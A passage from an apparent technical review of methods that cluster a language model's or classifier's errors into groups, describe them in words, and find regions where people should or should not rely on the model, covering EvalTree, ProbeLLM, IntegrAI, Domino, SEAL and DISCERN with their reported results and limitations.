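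Domino also has to be changed to work on a language model's free-form answers, because its formula assumes a fixed set of labels and predictions. A researcher could replace the labels and predictions with a single mark for right or wrong, but the groups would then no longer distinguish between kinds of error, which was one of Domino's advantages over Spotlight.

### Mapper graphs: joining neighbouring clusters

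Stringham and colleagues tested language models with a different way of combining embeddings and errors. They used Mapper graphs, a tool from topological data analysis, the study of the shape of data. Their method makes many small clusters without using the errors, then joins neighbouring clusters if that produces a better error group.

The first step is to calculate each embedding's norm, its distance from the origin. An embedding at (3, 4), for example, has a norm of 5. Stringham and colleagues divide the range of norms into 100 bands, each overlapping the next by half. If the bands are 0.2 wide, one might run from 4.9 to 5.1 and the next from 5.0 to 5.2, so a question whose embedding has a norm of 5.05 falls into both.

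Within each band, the DBSCAN algorithm groups questions that are densely packed. It starts a cluster at any question with enough close neighbours, adds those neighbours, and keeps extending the cluster from any of them that also have enough. Isolated questions stay out of every cluster. Unlike k-means, DBSCAN doesn't require the researcher to set the number of clusters in advance, but the researcher has to decide what counts as close and how many neighbours are enough.

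Each cluster becomes a node in the graph. Because the bands overlap, the same question can belong to two clusters, and the method links any two clusters that overlap in this way. It then looks at the nodes that contain wrong answers and gives each one a score:

error score = coverage × error ratio

The method joins two linked nodes if doing so gives a higher score. It continues until no merger raises the score, then keeps the highest-scoring groups.

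Suppose the model made 100 errors in total and one node has 6 wrong answers and 4 right ones. Its coverage is 0.06 and its error ratio is 1.5, so it scores 0.09. A linked node with 3 wrong and 3 right scores 0.03. If the two nodes share no questions, together they have 9 wrong and 7 right and score 0.116, so the method joins them. Another neighbour has 2 wrong and 6 right. Adding it would lower the score to 0.093, so the method leaves it out.

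This rule favours large groups more than it might seem to. For a group with w wrong answers and c right ones, the score is proportional to w²/c. Adding a small neighbour raises the score whenever the neighbour's error ratio, w/c, is more than half the group's own. A group with as many wrong answers as right ones has a ratio of 1, so it can take in neighbours with ratios only just above 0.5. Adding them reduces the group's ratio, which lowers the threshold for the next neighbour.

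In the earlier example of 1,000 questions, the broad groups would have higher error scores than the narrow ones. "Complex problems", which was too broad to be worth teaching, would score 0.27 and the whole test 0.25, while fractions would score 0.075 and dividing mixed numbers 0.08. The links prevent the method from putting everything in one cluster, since it can only join clusters that overlap. How well they do so depends on the bands, and it isn't obvious why questions with similar norms should have similar errors. Some embedding models give every text a norm of 1, in which case the bands would carry no information.

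The settings come from Explainable Mapper, a 2025 tool by Xinyuan Yan and colleagues in which language-model agents explain parts of an embedding space and check the explanations. Stringham and colleagues adapted the explaining step by giving GPT-4o all the wrong answers in a group and asking for one description. They scored the descriptions but not the groups, so a low score doesn't show whether the problem was the grouping or the wording.

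### EvalTree: embedding the skill instead of the question

In the cooking and travel example, clustering can group questions by unit conversion only to the extent that their embeddings capture it. In *EVALTREE*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025) give GPT-4o mini each test question with a correct solution, ask for a short phrase naming the skill required without the question's details, and embed that phrase instead of the question. A question about a recipe and one about a road trip might both become "converting between units of measurement". The phrases' embeddings would then be close together, so ordinary k-means would group the two questions.

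EvalTree builds a tree by applying k-means repeatedly. It starts with all the questions, tries every number of clusters from two to ten, and keeps the number with the best silhouette score, which is high when questions lie much closer to their own cluster than to the nearest other cluster. It then splits each cluster in the same way, down to single questions. A language model works back up the tree and summarizes the skills below each branch.

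The method looks at the model's errors only after the tree is complete. At each branch, a statistical test checks whether the model's accuracy is significantly below a threshold that the researcher chooses. A threshold of two thirds corresponds to an error ratio of 0.5. With that threshold and the usual 5% significance level, a branch of 100 questions is flagged if it has at least 42 wrong answers, and a branch of 20 if it has at least 11. The test guards against flagging small groups that look bad by chance, but a tree has many branches, so some will still be flagged by chance. Zeng and colleagues don't correct for this in the test, but suggest allowing for it when setting the threshold.

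The tree also helps choose how broad a warning should be. If a model does badly on algebra overall but well on the basic arithmetic operations within it, "algebra" would be a misleading label. EvalTree reports a branch only if all its sizeable sub-branches also pass the test. If one doesn't, it looks further down for a narrower weakness. Accuracy can vary widely within one subject. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, GPT-4o mini got 75.1% of problems right on counting combinations and arrangements but only 49.1% on using trigonometry to analyze geometric figures.

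To test whether EvalTree finds real weaknesses, Zeng and colleagues invented some. They wrote ten weaknesses for MATH, such as solving polynomial equations with Vieta's formulas, which relate an equation's coefficients to its solutions. They then simulated a model that got a question right with probability

0.7 × dᵐ,

where m is the number of weaknesses the question touches and d sets how severe they are. At d = 0.2, the simulated model gets 70% of ordinary questions right, 14% of those touching one weakness and less than 3% of those touching two. They did the same for WildChat, a collection of real requests to chatbots.

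The EvalTree paper compares its method with two that rely on language models instead of clustering. In TextDiff, a language model reads 50 questions that the tested model got wrong and 50 that it got right, then describes the tested model's weaknesses. QualEval uses a language model to list 20 skills, then assigns each question to two of them. At most list lengths, EvalTree's list matched the planted weaknesses better than the best list from either other method. For example, EvalTree identified a weakness with Vieta's formulas where the others reported broad problems with polynomials. To find 20 weaknesses on MATH, TextDiff cost about 20 times as much as EvalTree in language-model use, and QualEval about 8 times as much.

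This test suits EvalTree because the planted weaknesses are skills and EvalTree groups questions by skill. A weakness caused by a question's wording or length would be harder for EvalTree to find, since the skill phrase omits those details.

A second experiment tested whether the tree could predict accuracy on questions the model hadn't yet been given, which is closer to what users need. Zeng and colleagues built the tree from 4,000 MATH problems and set 1,000 aside. They placed each new problem in the tree by embedding its skill phrase and following the nearest cluster centre at each branch. Accuracy on new problems that landed in a weak branch was generally below the threshold. The results also held when they tested a tree built from MATH on college mathematics problems from another benchmark. This is good evidence that clusters can help predict where a model will fail on new questions.

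EvalTree uses a solution to write the skill phrase, but a user with an unsolved problem doesn't have one and may not realize which skill the problem needs. A language model could draft a solution. Zeng and colleagues did this for benchmarks that list only final answers, though they note that the drafts may contain mistakes. A person working from memory has to recognize the skill as part of the task.

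A model can also appear weak on a branch because its responses were marked badly. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot responses, Zeng and colleagues found a branch about sensitive communication on which two small models, Zephyr-7B and Alpaca 13B, ranked well above GPT-4. The branch contained many toxic requests, and voters tended to prefer models that complied to ones that refused. Teaching users that GPT-4 is weak at sensitive communication would present the voters' preferences as a fact about the model.

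### ProbeLLM: embedding the mistake

A model can get two questions wrong for different reasons even when they need the same skill. *PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) therefore embeds each question together with a description of the model's error. GPT-5.2 writes this description for each wrong answer by comparing the model's response with the correct answer. Huang and colleagues argue that embeddings of questions alone tend to group by topic and mix different kinds of error, as in the cooking and travel example. They give this as a reason for their design, not as an experimental finding.

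ProbeLLM also writes its own test questions. It starts with questions from existing benchmarks and alternates between trying new topics and making small changes to questions the model has already failed. It makes more attempts where it has found more failures. In the main experiments, it made 100 attempts starting from each of five benchmarks, or 500 per model.

It then clusters only the wrong answers, using HDBSCAN, a relative of DBSCAN. HDBSCAN can find both tight and loose clusters, while DBSCAN applies one standard of closeness everywhere. Both leave out isolated points, and the share left out is called the noise rate. The noise rate and the number of groups together give a rough idea of how much of the errors each group covers. With a noise rate of 37% and 19 groups, for example, the average group covers 63%/19, or about 3%, of the errors.

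| Model | Groups in benchmark errors (average size) | Groups in ProbeLLM's errors (average size) | Noise rate | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 (60) | 19 (13) | 37.0% | 3.3% |
| Ministral 14B | 6 (25) | 18 (11) | 37.5% | 3.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 (114) | 11 (14) | 50.5% | 4.5% |

Huang and colleagues consider the larger number of smaller groups an advantage because it gives a more detailed picture of each model's failures. That is probably right for developers, but for teaching users it has drawbacks as well as benefits. A user of Llama 3.1 8B who learned all 19 patterns would still have no warning about more than a third of the errors ProbeLLM found, and any single lesson would cover very few of them.

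The groups don't have a meaningful error ratio either. ProbeLLM searches for questions that the model will fail, so its error rates are much higher than a user would see. It also keeps the questions that the model answered correctly during the search, and uses those nearest to a group's edge to help describe where the failures stop.

In a separate comparison, OpenAI's newer models had fewer groups of errors, but Mistral's did not. GPT-3.5-turbo had 16 groups and an average error rate of 75%, while GPT-5.2 had 5 groups and an error rate of 29%. The oldest and newest Mistral models both had 16 groups, although the error rate fell from 81% to 57%. Across the twelve models in the main experiment, the number of groups rose with the error rate, with a correlation of 0.86. Huang and colleagues take this to mean that weaker models fail in more varied ways. That may be true, but a model that fails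 more often in a fixed number of attempts also gives HDBSCAN more points to cluster, which would tend to produce more groups anyway. One of GPT-5.2's groups concerned hyperfine splitting in a kind of spectroscopy, which would matter to very few users.

Huang and colleagues showed five annotators, all from computer science, sets of five failures, four from one group and one from another. The annotators picked out the odd one 93% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. This shows that the failures in a group resemble one another, but not that they share the same kind of mistake, because a group based purely on topic could pass the same test.

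The groups also depend somewhat on the settings. Huang and colleagues tried five values for each of two HDBSCAN settings. For every pair of failures that shared a group at least once, they counted how often the pair stayed together. The average ranged from 55% to 82% across four models. They describe the groups as largely stable, which seems fair at 82%. At 55%, however, such pairs were separated or left out as noise almost half the time on average. A lesson based on such a group might have been different if the researchers had chosen another value.

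A group based on mistakes, like other patterns that appear only in a model's answers, is useful for warning users in advance only if the mistake tends to occur with something visible in the question. "Fails to convert units" can easily be turned into a warning about questions with mixed units, but a model could drop a minus sign halfway through almost any calculation.

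## Finding regions where people should change whether they rely on the model

A model can make many errors in a region and still be the user's best option there. Suppose a model gets 60% of the questions in a region right and a user working alone gets 45% right. The error ratio is 40/60, or 0.67, above the 0.5 cutoff, so the region would get a warning. A user who followed the warning would get 45 of every 100 questions right instead of 60.

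The opposite can happen too. If a model gets 90% of questions about drug doses right, its error ratio is 0.11 and the region would not be flagged. But a pharmacist who gets 98% right alone would get eight fewer right in every 100 by relying on the model's answers.

IntegrAI searches for reliance regions, where people should change whether they rely on the model, rather than failure regions, where the model often errs. To find a reliance region, researchers need to know how well people do without the model and whether they already rely on it.

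The better kind of region to teach depends on what users can do instead of asking the model. If a wrong answer in the first example does twice as much harm as a right one does good, using the model for 100 questions scores 60 − 80 = −20, answering alone scores 45 − 110 = −65, and leaving them all blank scores 0. Users should therefore use the model if they have to answer, but heed the warning if they can wait and ask an expert.

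### The best decision for each input

Mozannar and colleagues define the best reliance decision for an input by comparing two losses:

r*ᵢ = 1 if ℓ(yᵢ, hᵢ) > ℓ(yᵢ, ŷᵢ), and 0 otherwise

Here yᵢ is the correct answer to input i, hᵢ is the person's answer without help, and ŷᵢ is the model's answer. The loss ℓ measures how bad an answer is, and in the simplest case it is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. An r* of 1 means "use the model's answer" and 0 means "ignore it". If the person and the model are both right or both wrong, r* is 0.

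In the first example, if the user's mistakes have nothing to do with the model's, 100 questions divide up like this:

| | User right alone | User wrong alone |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 27 | 33 |
| Model wrong | 18 | 22 |

The decision matters for 51 of the questions, with the model the better choice for 33 and the user for 18. Someone who chose perfectly would get 78 right, but someone following a single rule for the whole region would get at most 60. Splitting the region might improve on that if some feature of the questions separates the 33 from the 18.

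How much a lesson helps also depends on the person's prior habit, or how they would decide without training. Mozannar and colleagues measure the gain from a rule by adding up, over the inputs in a region, the loss under the prior habit minus the loss under the rule. If users now rely on the model for a random half of the 100 questions, they get 52.5 right on average, and following the rule "use the model" would get them 7.5 more. If they already use it every time, the rule adds nothing. Similarly, a warning about a model's worst weakness doesn't help if everyone already avoids relying on the model there.

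MIT News' *Automated system teaches users when to collaborate with an AI assistant* explains that the regions capture cases where people trusted a wrong prediction and cases where they rejected a right one. The gain can come from correcting either kind of mistake. A method that looks only for the model's errors would miss the second kind.

Mozannar and colleagues' framework includes a third option, in which the person combines the model's advice with their own reasoning, but they left it for future work. Many people use chatbots this way, reading an answer and checking the parts that look doubtful. This could make them more accurate than either they or the model would be alone, so comparing the model's accuracy with the person's isn't enough to decide what the person should do.

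### Choosing examples for a learner who generalizes from memory

The comparison between person and model comes from an earlier method. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021), Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag set out to choose the few examples that would teach a person most about an AI. This required a model of how people learn from examples.

They assume that a person's own skill at the task stays fixed and that only the decision to rely on the AI changes. They also assume that a learner remembers each teaching example along with its lesson, "use the AI" or "don't", because research suggests that people make decisions by recalling similar past experiences. Each example has a radius, which sets how similar a new case must be for the lesson to apply. If a new case falls within the radius of several examples, the learner follows the lesson with the most support,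 giving more weight to more similar examples. If it falls within none, the learner decides as they did before the teaching.

For example, suppose a new question has a similarity of 0.9 to an example that taught "use the AI", and of 0.6 and 0.5 to two examples that taught "don't". If the question falls within all three examples' radii, "don't" wins by 1.1 to 0.9. If it falls outside the third example's radius, "use the AI" wins by 0.9 to 0.6.

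The selection algorithm is greedy, meaning it makes the best choice at each step without planning ahead. It starts with no examples and calculates, for every possible example and radius, how many mistakes the simulated learner and the AI would make together if that pair were added. It keeps the pair that reduces their joint loss most, then repeats until it has enough examples.

A consistency constraint limits a lesson's radius by requiring that at least a share α of the cases within it have the same best decision as the example. At α = 1, a lesson is never wrong within its radius, but the radius may be tiny. Setting α = 0 removes the constraint, so a lesson can cover more cases, but with some exceptions.

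For α = 1, Mozannar and colleagues prove a guarantee:

loss with the chosen examples ≤ 0.63 × loss with the best possible set + 0.37 × loss with no teaching

The exact weights are 1 − 1/e and 1/e. If the old habit leads to 100 mistakes and the best set of the same size would leave 40, the greedy set leaves at most 62. The proof works because each new example adds less when others already cover the same region. It also assumes that the learner picks up each radius exactly as taught, which real people may not do.

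To find out which information about the learner matters most, the researchers simulated people who were more accurate than the AI but relied on it too much. They taught each simulated person 30 examples, then compared the results with those of an ideal learner who always chose their own answer or the AI's, depending on which had the lower error rate on that kind of question.

| Condition | Accuracy below the ideal (percentage points) |
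|---|---|
| Researchers know the learner's accuracy and habit | 6.4 |
| Researchers don't know the habit | 6.9 |
| Learner misjudges the radii | 9.7 |
| Researchers don't know the learner's accuracy | 13.5 |
| Researchers know neither, and the learner misjudges the radii | 15.1 |
| No teaching | 16.7 |

Teaching closed about 10 of the 16.7 points with full information. It closed only about 3 without information about where the learner was accurate, although that result varied a lot between trials. Not knowing the habit made almost no difference. The accuracy information can be rough, because the estimated error rate for each kind of question could be off by 25 percentage points without noticeable harm.

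Careful selection helped most when there were few examples. In another simulation, on small photographs of ten kinds of object, an expert was perfect on six kinds and guessed on the rest. Four well-chosen examples raised accuracy from 91.0% to 96.3%, compared with 94.6% for four examples that a clustering method had picked as typical. With 14 examples, both methods reached 96.5%. The result for four examples is more relevant because people can remember only so many.

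### IntegrAI's region search

Like the earlier method, IntegrAI takes into account how the model compares with people and their existing habit of relying on it or not, but its search for regions is more flexible. The earlier method had to centre each region on an actual example and use a fixed measure of similarity, whereas IntegrAI can put the centre anywhere and learns which parts of the embedding should count towards similarity.

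The search begins with data on how people answer questions with and without the model. The answers given without it show how accurate people are alone. When the model's advice is in view, people also have a button marked "Use AI Answer", and pressing it counts as relying on the model. This measure misses anyone who changed their mind after seeing the model's answer and then selected that answer directly.

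For the driving images, Mozannar and colleagues collected both kinds of data from 25 participants on 400 images. They trained random forests, which combine the outputs of many decision trees, to predict what people would have done on the other images. The region search used about 7,000 images, only about 6% of which had real human data. The researchers adjusted the predictions to match people's overall accuracy and reliance, but the predicted mistakes may still be on the wrong images, and the search depends on where those mistakes are.

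Each region has a centre c, a radius γ and a scaling vector w, which is a list of weights, one for each coordinate. An input belongs to the region if

‖w ∘ ((e, a) − c)‖ < γ

Here e is the input's embedding and a is the model's advice, added as extra coordinates. The symbol ∘ multiplies each coordinate's difference from the centre by that coordinate's weight, and the bars denote the length of the resulting vector. A coordinate with a weight near zero has little effect on which points fall in the region.

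The earlier example of cooking and travel questions shows why this helps. K-means grouped those questions by topic, but the model's errors were all on unit conversions, at positions (0, 2) and (10, 2). If we centre the region at (5, 2), multiply horizontal differences by 0.1 and leave vertical ones unchanged, the conversion questions are 0.5 from the centre and the others are about 2.06 away. A radius of 1 then includes all four errors and no other questions. Real embeddings, however, may spread "needs a conversion" across hundreds of coordinates that also carry other information, so weighting each coordinate separately may not isolate it.

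Including the model's advice lets a region depend on the model's output as well as its input. For example, a region could cover night-time highway images where the detector reports a traffic light, but not those where it reports none.

Each region's share of the data must fall between a minimum, as in Spotlight, and a maximum. Its gain must also reach a minimum. Finally, the best decision must be the same for a share α of its inputs, as in the earlier method.

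The agreement limit can rule out useful regions because r* treats ties, where the model and the user are both right or both wrong, as cases for ignoring the model. In the region where the model is right 60% of the time and the user 45%, "use the model" is the better rule, but r* is 1 for only 33 of the 100 questions. The rest are 49 ties and 18 questions that only the user gets right. Requiring half the inputs to favour the model would therefore exclude this region, even though relying on the model there gives 15 more correct answers than working alone.

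To find the best region, the algorithm has to adjust the centre, weights and radius a little at a time. The difficulty is that membership is all or nothing. A small shift in the centre usually changes nothing, then suddenly adds or drops an input, so the algorithm can't tell which direction is an improvement. IntegrAI replaces the sharp edge with a smooth one while it searches:

membership = σ(20 × (γ − d)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

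An input's membership in a region depends on d, its weighted distance from the centre. With a radius of 1, an input at d = 0.9 counts as 88% inside, one at 1.0 as 50% and one at 1.1 as 12%. The algorithm multiplies each input's membership by the gain from applying the rule to it and adds up the results. It then subtracts a penalty for breaking the limits on size and agreement, so a region can break them slightly if the gain is large enough.

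A standard optimization method then searches for the region with the highest total. It can get stuck at a local maximum, so IntegrAI makes short runs from a set of typical data points and continues from the best one for 2,000 rounds. It does this once for "use the model" and once for "ignore it", then keeps the better region.

IntegrAI adds regions one at a time and recalculates the gains after each. Suppose a candidate region would correct 25 mistakes, but an earlier region already corrects 20 of them. The candidate's gain is only 5, so the algorithm will probably choose a different region. This keeps it from repeatedly choosing regions that teach the same lesson. When an input falls in several regions, the majority vote of their rules applies, and when it falls in none, the person's old habit applies. The earlier method's guarantee does not cover this search, which may miss the best region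 at any step.

For the MMLU trial with people, Mozannar and colleagues ran the search twice. The first run used the questions' embeddings and subject names and produced ten regions. The second used embeddings of GPT-3.5's explanations and produced two. Participants learned the seven regions with the highest gain. Because the first run used subject names, it doesn't show that IntegrAI could have found the same ten regions without them.

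### Tests with simulated people

Before the trials, Mozannar and colleagues tested whether the regions would reduce errors if people followed the rules perfectly. They used four datasets: the driving images, MMLU, photographs to check for a person, and sentences to sort by sentiment. The model for MMLU was Flan-T5, which is older and smaller than GPT-3.5. For each rival method, they found the regions and assigned each region the better of the two rules. "Double-greedy" is the 2022 method without its consistency constraint.

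| Team error with ten regions | IntegrAI | Domino | K-means | Double-greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving images | 17.8% | 18.9% | 19.0% | 18.9% |
| MMLU | 45.3% | 48.1% | 45.3% | 46.1% |
| Person in photograph | 22.6% | 22.7% | 23.2% | 23.8% |
| Sentiment | 20.2% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |

IntegrAI has a clear lead only on the driving images, where it makes about one fewer mistake per 100 images. On MMLU it ties with k-means, which uses no information about people or errors. Its lead over Domino on the photographs and its deficit on sentiment are both within the margin of error.

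These tests also provide little evidence about the main advantage of reliance regions. The simulated person on MMLU had a 50% chance of being right on every question, so it was better to ignore the model wherever its error rate was above 50%, which is an error ratio of 1. On the driving images the person was right 80% of the time, so the cutoff was an error ratio of 0.25. When the person is equally good at everything, a reliance region is a failure region with a particular cutoff. The simulated person's habit of relying on the model was also random, so there was no pattern of misplaced trust to correct. The sentiment test used real annotators' judgements, and the four methods' results were almost identical.

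In a second test, the researchers checked whether the algorithm could recover regions they had planted. They simulated a person and an AI, each with two strong regions and two weak ones. A region could be a subject in MMLU or a kind of weather in the driving images. The simulated person and AI were each 95% accurate in their strong regions, 60% in their weak ones and 75% elsewhere.

They scored the results with the adjusted Rand index, which compares two ways of grouping the same items. For every pair of items, it checks whether the two groupings agree, either by putting the pair together or by keeping it apart. It then corrects for chance:

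adjusted index = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two groupings agree on 70% of pairs and would agree on 64% by chance, the index is (0.70 − 0.64)/(1 − 0.64), or about 0.17. The index is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for random ones.

The longer version of Mozannar and colleagues' paper reports different scores from the version in the conference proceedings. The longer version lets a region hold up to 20% of the data and requires 80% agreement on the best decision. The proceedings version sets these limits at 10% and 50%.

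| Adjusted Rand index | IntegrAI (longer version) | Best rival | IntegrAI (proceedings) | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving images | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| MMLU | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| Objects in photographs | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

On the two sets of images, IntegrAI and the competing methods recovered almost none of the planted structure in either version. IntegrAI did better on MMLU, probably because the planted regions there were school subjects, which text embeddings separate well. The gap between 0.17 and 0.41 suggests that the settings matter a great deal, although the two versions may differ in other ways.

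The agreement limit may be part of the problem. In a planted region where the AI is right 95% of the time and the person 60%, the AI is right and the person wrong on only 38% of inputs if their mistakes are unrelated. "Use the AI" therefore cannot reach 80% agreement, or even 50%.

A method can lower team error without recovering the true regions, for instance by covering half of one weak region and part of another. That would be enough for software that tells the user what to do on each input. It is a bigger problem for teaching, because a region that mixes unrelated inputs may have no accurate description a person could learn.

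### The data an ordinary benchmark lacks

Researchers can find failure regions using only a model's results on an ordinary benchmark. To find reliance regions, they also need data on how people answer the same questions without the model and when they choose to rely on it. Mozannar told MIT News that the amount of available data is the biggest limitation of this kind of training.

The 2022 simulations suggest spending most of the effort on collecting people's unaided answers, since knowing their habit of relying on the model added little. Researchers can also reuse unaided answers after an update because they don't depend on the model, whereas people's habits may change as they get used to the new version.

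The harder problem is that data from 25 participants describes an average user, and a specialist may need to rely on the model in different regions than the average user does. Suppose most people get 45% of a set of medical questions right and the model gets 60%. Under a rule based on most people's answers, even a nurse who gets 80% right should use the model. Mozannar and colleagues suggest adapting the lessons to each person using a few of their answers, but they haven't tested this. A failure region describes only the model, which avoids the problem but leaves the nurse to compare the model's accuracy with their own.

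IntegrAI can also run without human data, and Stringham and colleagues ran it this way to test whether it could find known failure patterns. They assumed that the model does well everywhere and had IntegrAI search for groups that contradict that assumption. Each group had to contain between 3% and 20% of the questions, and they set the agreement limit at 33% to match an error ratio of 0.5. Because this setup searches for failure regions, their results don't measure how well IntegrAI finds the reliance regions it was designed to find.

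## Describing a group of errors in words

In Stage 2, researchers find a group of errors and then describe it so that they can teach it to users. The description needs to fit most of the inputs in the group and few outside it.

### Choosing a phrase from a list

Domino, the slice-discovery method for image classifiers, chooses its descriptions from a fixed list of phrases. It can compare the phrases with images because CLIP gives both comparable embeddings. Domino averages the embeddings of a group's images and subtracts the average embedding of the class that most of them belong to. It then takes the dot product of the result with each phrase's embedding and returns the phrase with the highest value.

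The subtraction removes what the group has in common with the rest of its class. Suppose a car detector often misses taxis. The taxi photographs average (0.9, 0.4), while car photographs in general average (0.9, 0.1). The phrase "car" is at (1.0, 0.1) and "taxi" is at (0.7, 0.7). Without the subtraction, "car" would score higher than "taxi" (0.94 to 0.91), because every photograph in the group shows a car. The subtraction leaves (0, 0.3), and "taxi" then scores higher than "car" (0.21 to 0.03).

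Eyuboglu and colleagues tested this on photographs by checking whether Domino's top-ranked phrase was the name of the true slice or a synonym. It was for 34.7% of rare slices, 39.0% of noisy-label slices and 41.0% of correlation slices. The right name was in the top ten about half the time. These are good results for a list of thousands of phrases, especially as some misses probably come from the clustering, since Domino can't name a slice it hasn't found. But the test favours a fixed list, because the true slices were categories already labelled in the datasets, and many of those have short, common names.

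Descriptions chosen from a list are limited to what someone put on it. For one set of photographs, the researchers put each of the 10,000 most common words on English Wikipedia into the phrase "a photo of ...". That list has no entry for "highways at night with no cars", and a similar list for school questions would have none for "dividing mixed numbers". Adding every combination soon becomes impractical, since 10,000 words make 100 million ordered pairs. For portraits of celebrities, the researchers used thirty templates with blanks for a language model to fill in, but writing templates means guessing what kind of feature might matter.

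For medical data, Domino used phrases from doctors' reports. When a seizure detector did badly on young patients, Domino picked out report fragments that mentioned young age, which was possible only because the doctors had written about age.

### Asking a language model for a label

A language model can instead write a new description for each group. *SEAL* (Rajani, Liang and colleagues, 2022) does this for classifiers that judge whether a review is positive or negative. It takes the reviews with the highest loss, usually the top 1% or 2%, and clusters them with k-means. It then gives each cluster to GPT-3 and asks for a short, precise label.

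GPT-3 could take in only about 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words) at once, so the tool cut off any text past that limit. Groups of more than 25 reviews also often got labels as generic as "customer reviews of products", so Rajani and colleagues split large groups until each had fewer than 25. Splitting makes the labels more specific, but each one covers fewer errors.

To check the labels, the researchers measured the classifier's accuracy on all the test set reviews that matched each label. They published 16 labels, leaving out generic ones, and accuracy for each was 5 to 28 percentage points below the overall figure. However, only "SD card reviews" had an error ratio above 0.5, and that group contained 13 reviews. Its measured accuracy may also be too low, because the label came from errors on the same test set.

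GPT-3 is asked for topics or concepts, so most of its labels name a subject even if the errors have another cause. For example, a classifier called Albert did poorly on a group labeled "dentist reviews". In a case study of the same classifier, a person using the tool reads the worst errors and notices reviews by customers who expected a bad experience but had a good one. Such reviews could be about any business, so a warning about dentists wouldn't help a user recognize them.

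Some groups of apparent errors came from mistakes in the dataset rather than weaknesses in the classifier. Rajani and colleagues found groups with labels such as "terrible food" whose reviews the dataset had marked as positive. The classifier was right in many of these cases, so a warning would have taught users to distrust correct answers.

### Showing the language model what lies outside

SEAL shows the language model only the errors inside a group, so the model can't tell when a label is too broad. IntegrAI also shows it examples from outside. Each example needs a text version, which for an image is a caption. The description algorithm then has four steps:

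1. Take 15 random examples from inside the region and 5 from outside, and ask a language model for a sentence that tells them apart.
2. Embed the sentence, then find the outside example most similar to it and the inside example least similar to it.
3. Add both examples to the original sets and ask for a new sentence.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times and keep the last sentence.

In step 2, the sentence probably covers the outside example by mistake and probably misses the inside example.

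Mozannar and colleagues illustrate this with a region of photographs showing highways at night with no cars. The first summary was "The highway during the night with clear, rainy or snowy weather". It left out the lack of cars because the captions mention cars only when there are some. The example outside the region most similar to this summary was a city street at night with a lot of cars, and the example inside the region least similar to it was a highway at night in clear weather. With both added, the new summary described a clear highway and contrasted it with busy city streets. After one more round, the summary described a "clear and uncongested highway during the night". This is much closer, though "uncongested" also covers highways with a few cars.

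The loop uses the same kind of embeddings as the clustering. If they mostly capture topic, as in the earlier example of cooking and travel questions, the closest outside example will usually be on the same topic. Such an example could still help. If the first summary is "cooking questions with quantities", an outside question about how many eggs to use would show the language model that cooking isn't what defines the group. But the loop never checks whether a new sentence fits the region better than the old one, so a rewrite can make the description worse.

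Mozannar and colleagues measured what each part contributes using 73 sets of captioned photographs. All the photographs in a set contained the same object, such as an apple, and the task was to name it. They scored each description by how similar its embedding was to that of the object's name. The standard errors were about 2 to 3 points.

| Method | Similarity to the true name |
|---|---|
| Most representative existing caption | 39.8 |
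| SEAL | 44.1 |
| IntegrAI without outside examples | 65.1 |
| IntegrAI with outside examples, no rewrites | 67.0 |
| IntegrAI with outside examples, five rewrites | 66.0 |
| IntegrAI with outside examples, ten rewrites | 68.0 |

For the apple photographs, IntegrAI wrote "fruit" without outside examples and "apple" with outside examples and five rewrites. The method aims for this kind of improvement, but the average gains are small. Outside examples add about 2 points and ten rewrites add 1 more, both within the margin of error. Outside examples also improve scores on three other measures, which compare wording or meaning, so their benefit is probably real but modest.

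Some of the difference may come from the instructions, which also changed between versions. They called for a single word in the version without outside examples, but for more than one word in the version with them. The much larger gap between SEAL and IntegrAI must also have another cause, since it is 21 points even when neither method uses outside examples.

Automatic scores are even less reliable for longer descriptions. For the highway photographs, SEAL produced "Highway Nighttime Weather Conditions", which doesn't mention cars. IntegrAI's description mentioned light traffic, but SEAL's scored higher on standard measures of caption quality.

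Naming a single object is also much easier than describing the regions IntegrAI finds in practice. In the driving trial, one of its ten descriptions covered "city streets and highways with varying weather conditions, traffic, and signage", which fits almost any picture taken from a car. Another contrasted its region with "the outside examples", which would mean little to someone who hadn't seen the instruction. For this trial, Mozannar and colleagues used an earlier instruction that they say works slightly worse. That may partly explain the poor descriptions, but the regions may also have mixed unrelated images.

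Participants in the driving trial saw example images and accuracy figures with each description and could have learned from those too, so the trial's success is not evidence that the descriptions were good.

### Checking the description against each example

Menon and Srivastava (2024), in *DISCERN*, first found clusters of texts where a classifier's error rate was above its overall rate. GPT-3.5 then wrote a description of each cluster. A second language model, Mixtral, did the check that IntegrAI lacks. It read texts from inside and outside the cluster and judged whether the description fitted each one. GPT-3.5 used these judgements to revise the description. Using a different model as the judge reduces the risk that a model will accept its own descriptions too readily.

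The loop stops when the description fits more than 80% of the texts inside the cluster and less than 20% of those outside, or after five rounds. The researchers used only descriptions that met both limits. Even these descriptions can be imprecise, because a small cluster has far more texts outside it than inside. If a cluster holds 50 of 1,000 texts, a description could pass by fitting 41 texts inside and 189 outside. Only 18% of the texts it fits would then belong to the cluster, so most of the questions a user avoided because of it would be outside the cluster.

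The revisions can be slight. One cluster of news articles included a court ruling on blocking websites and a dispute over who regulates internet phone calls. In the first description, science and technology articles "discuss legal and regulatory challenges" in those industries. In the final one, such issues "are debated in various news articles". Menon and Srivastava consider the mention of debate a useful refinement, but it is hard to see how it would help a reader pick out these articles.

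In their main test, the researchers checked whether the descriptions could help fix the classifier. They had GPT-3.5 write 1,000 new training texts, either from the descriptions or from example texts alone, and retrained the classifier on the enlarged set.

| Accuracy after retraining | Question types | News topics | Sentiment of Covid tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 58.5% | 75.8% | 47.7% |
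| New texts from examples alone | 78.0% | 80.7% | 48.1% |
| New texts from first descriptions | 79.0% | 81.0% | 48.6% |
| New texts from refined descriptions | 79.2% | 83.4% | 49.1% |

Refined descriptions did best on all three tasks, but only the result for news topics was statistically significant. On question types, almost all of the improvement came from more training data. Refinement raised the classifier's final accuracy there by only 0.2 points, while using an older embedding model for the clustering lowered it by 11 points, from 79.2% to 68.2%.

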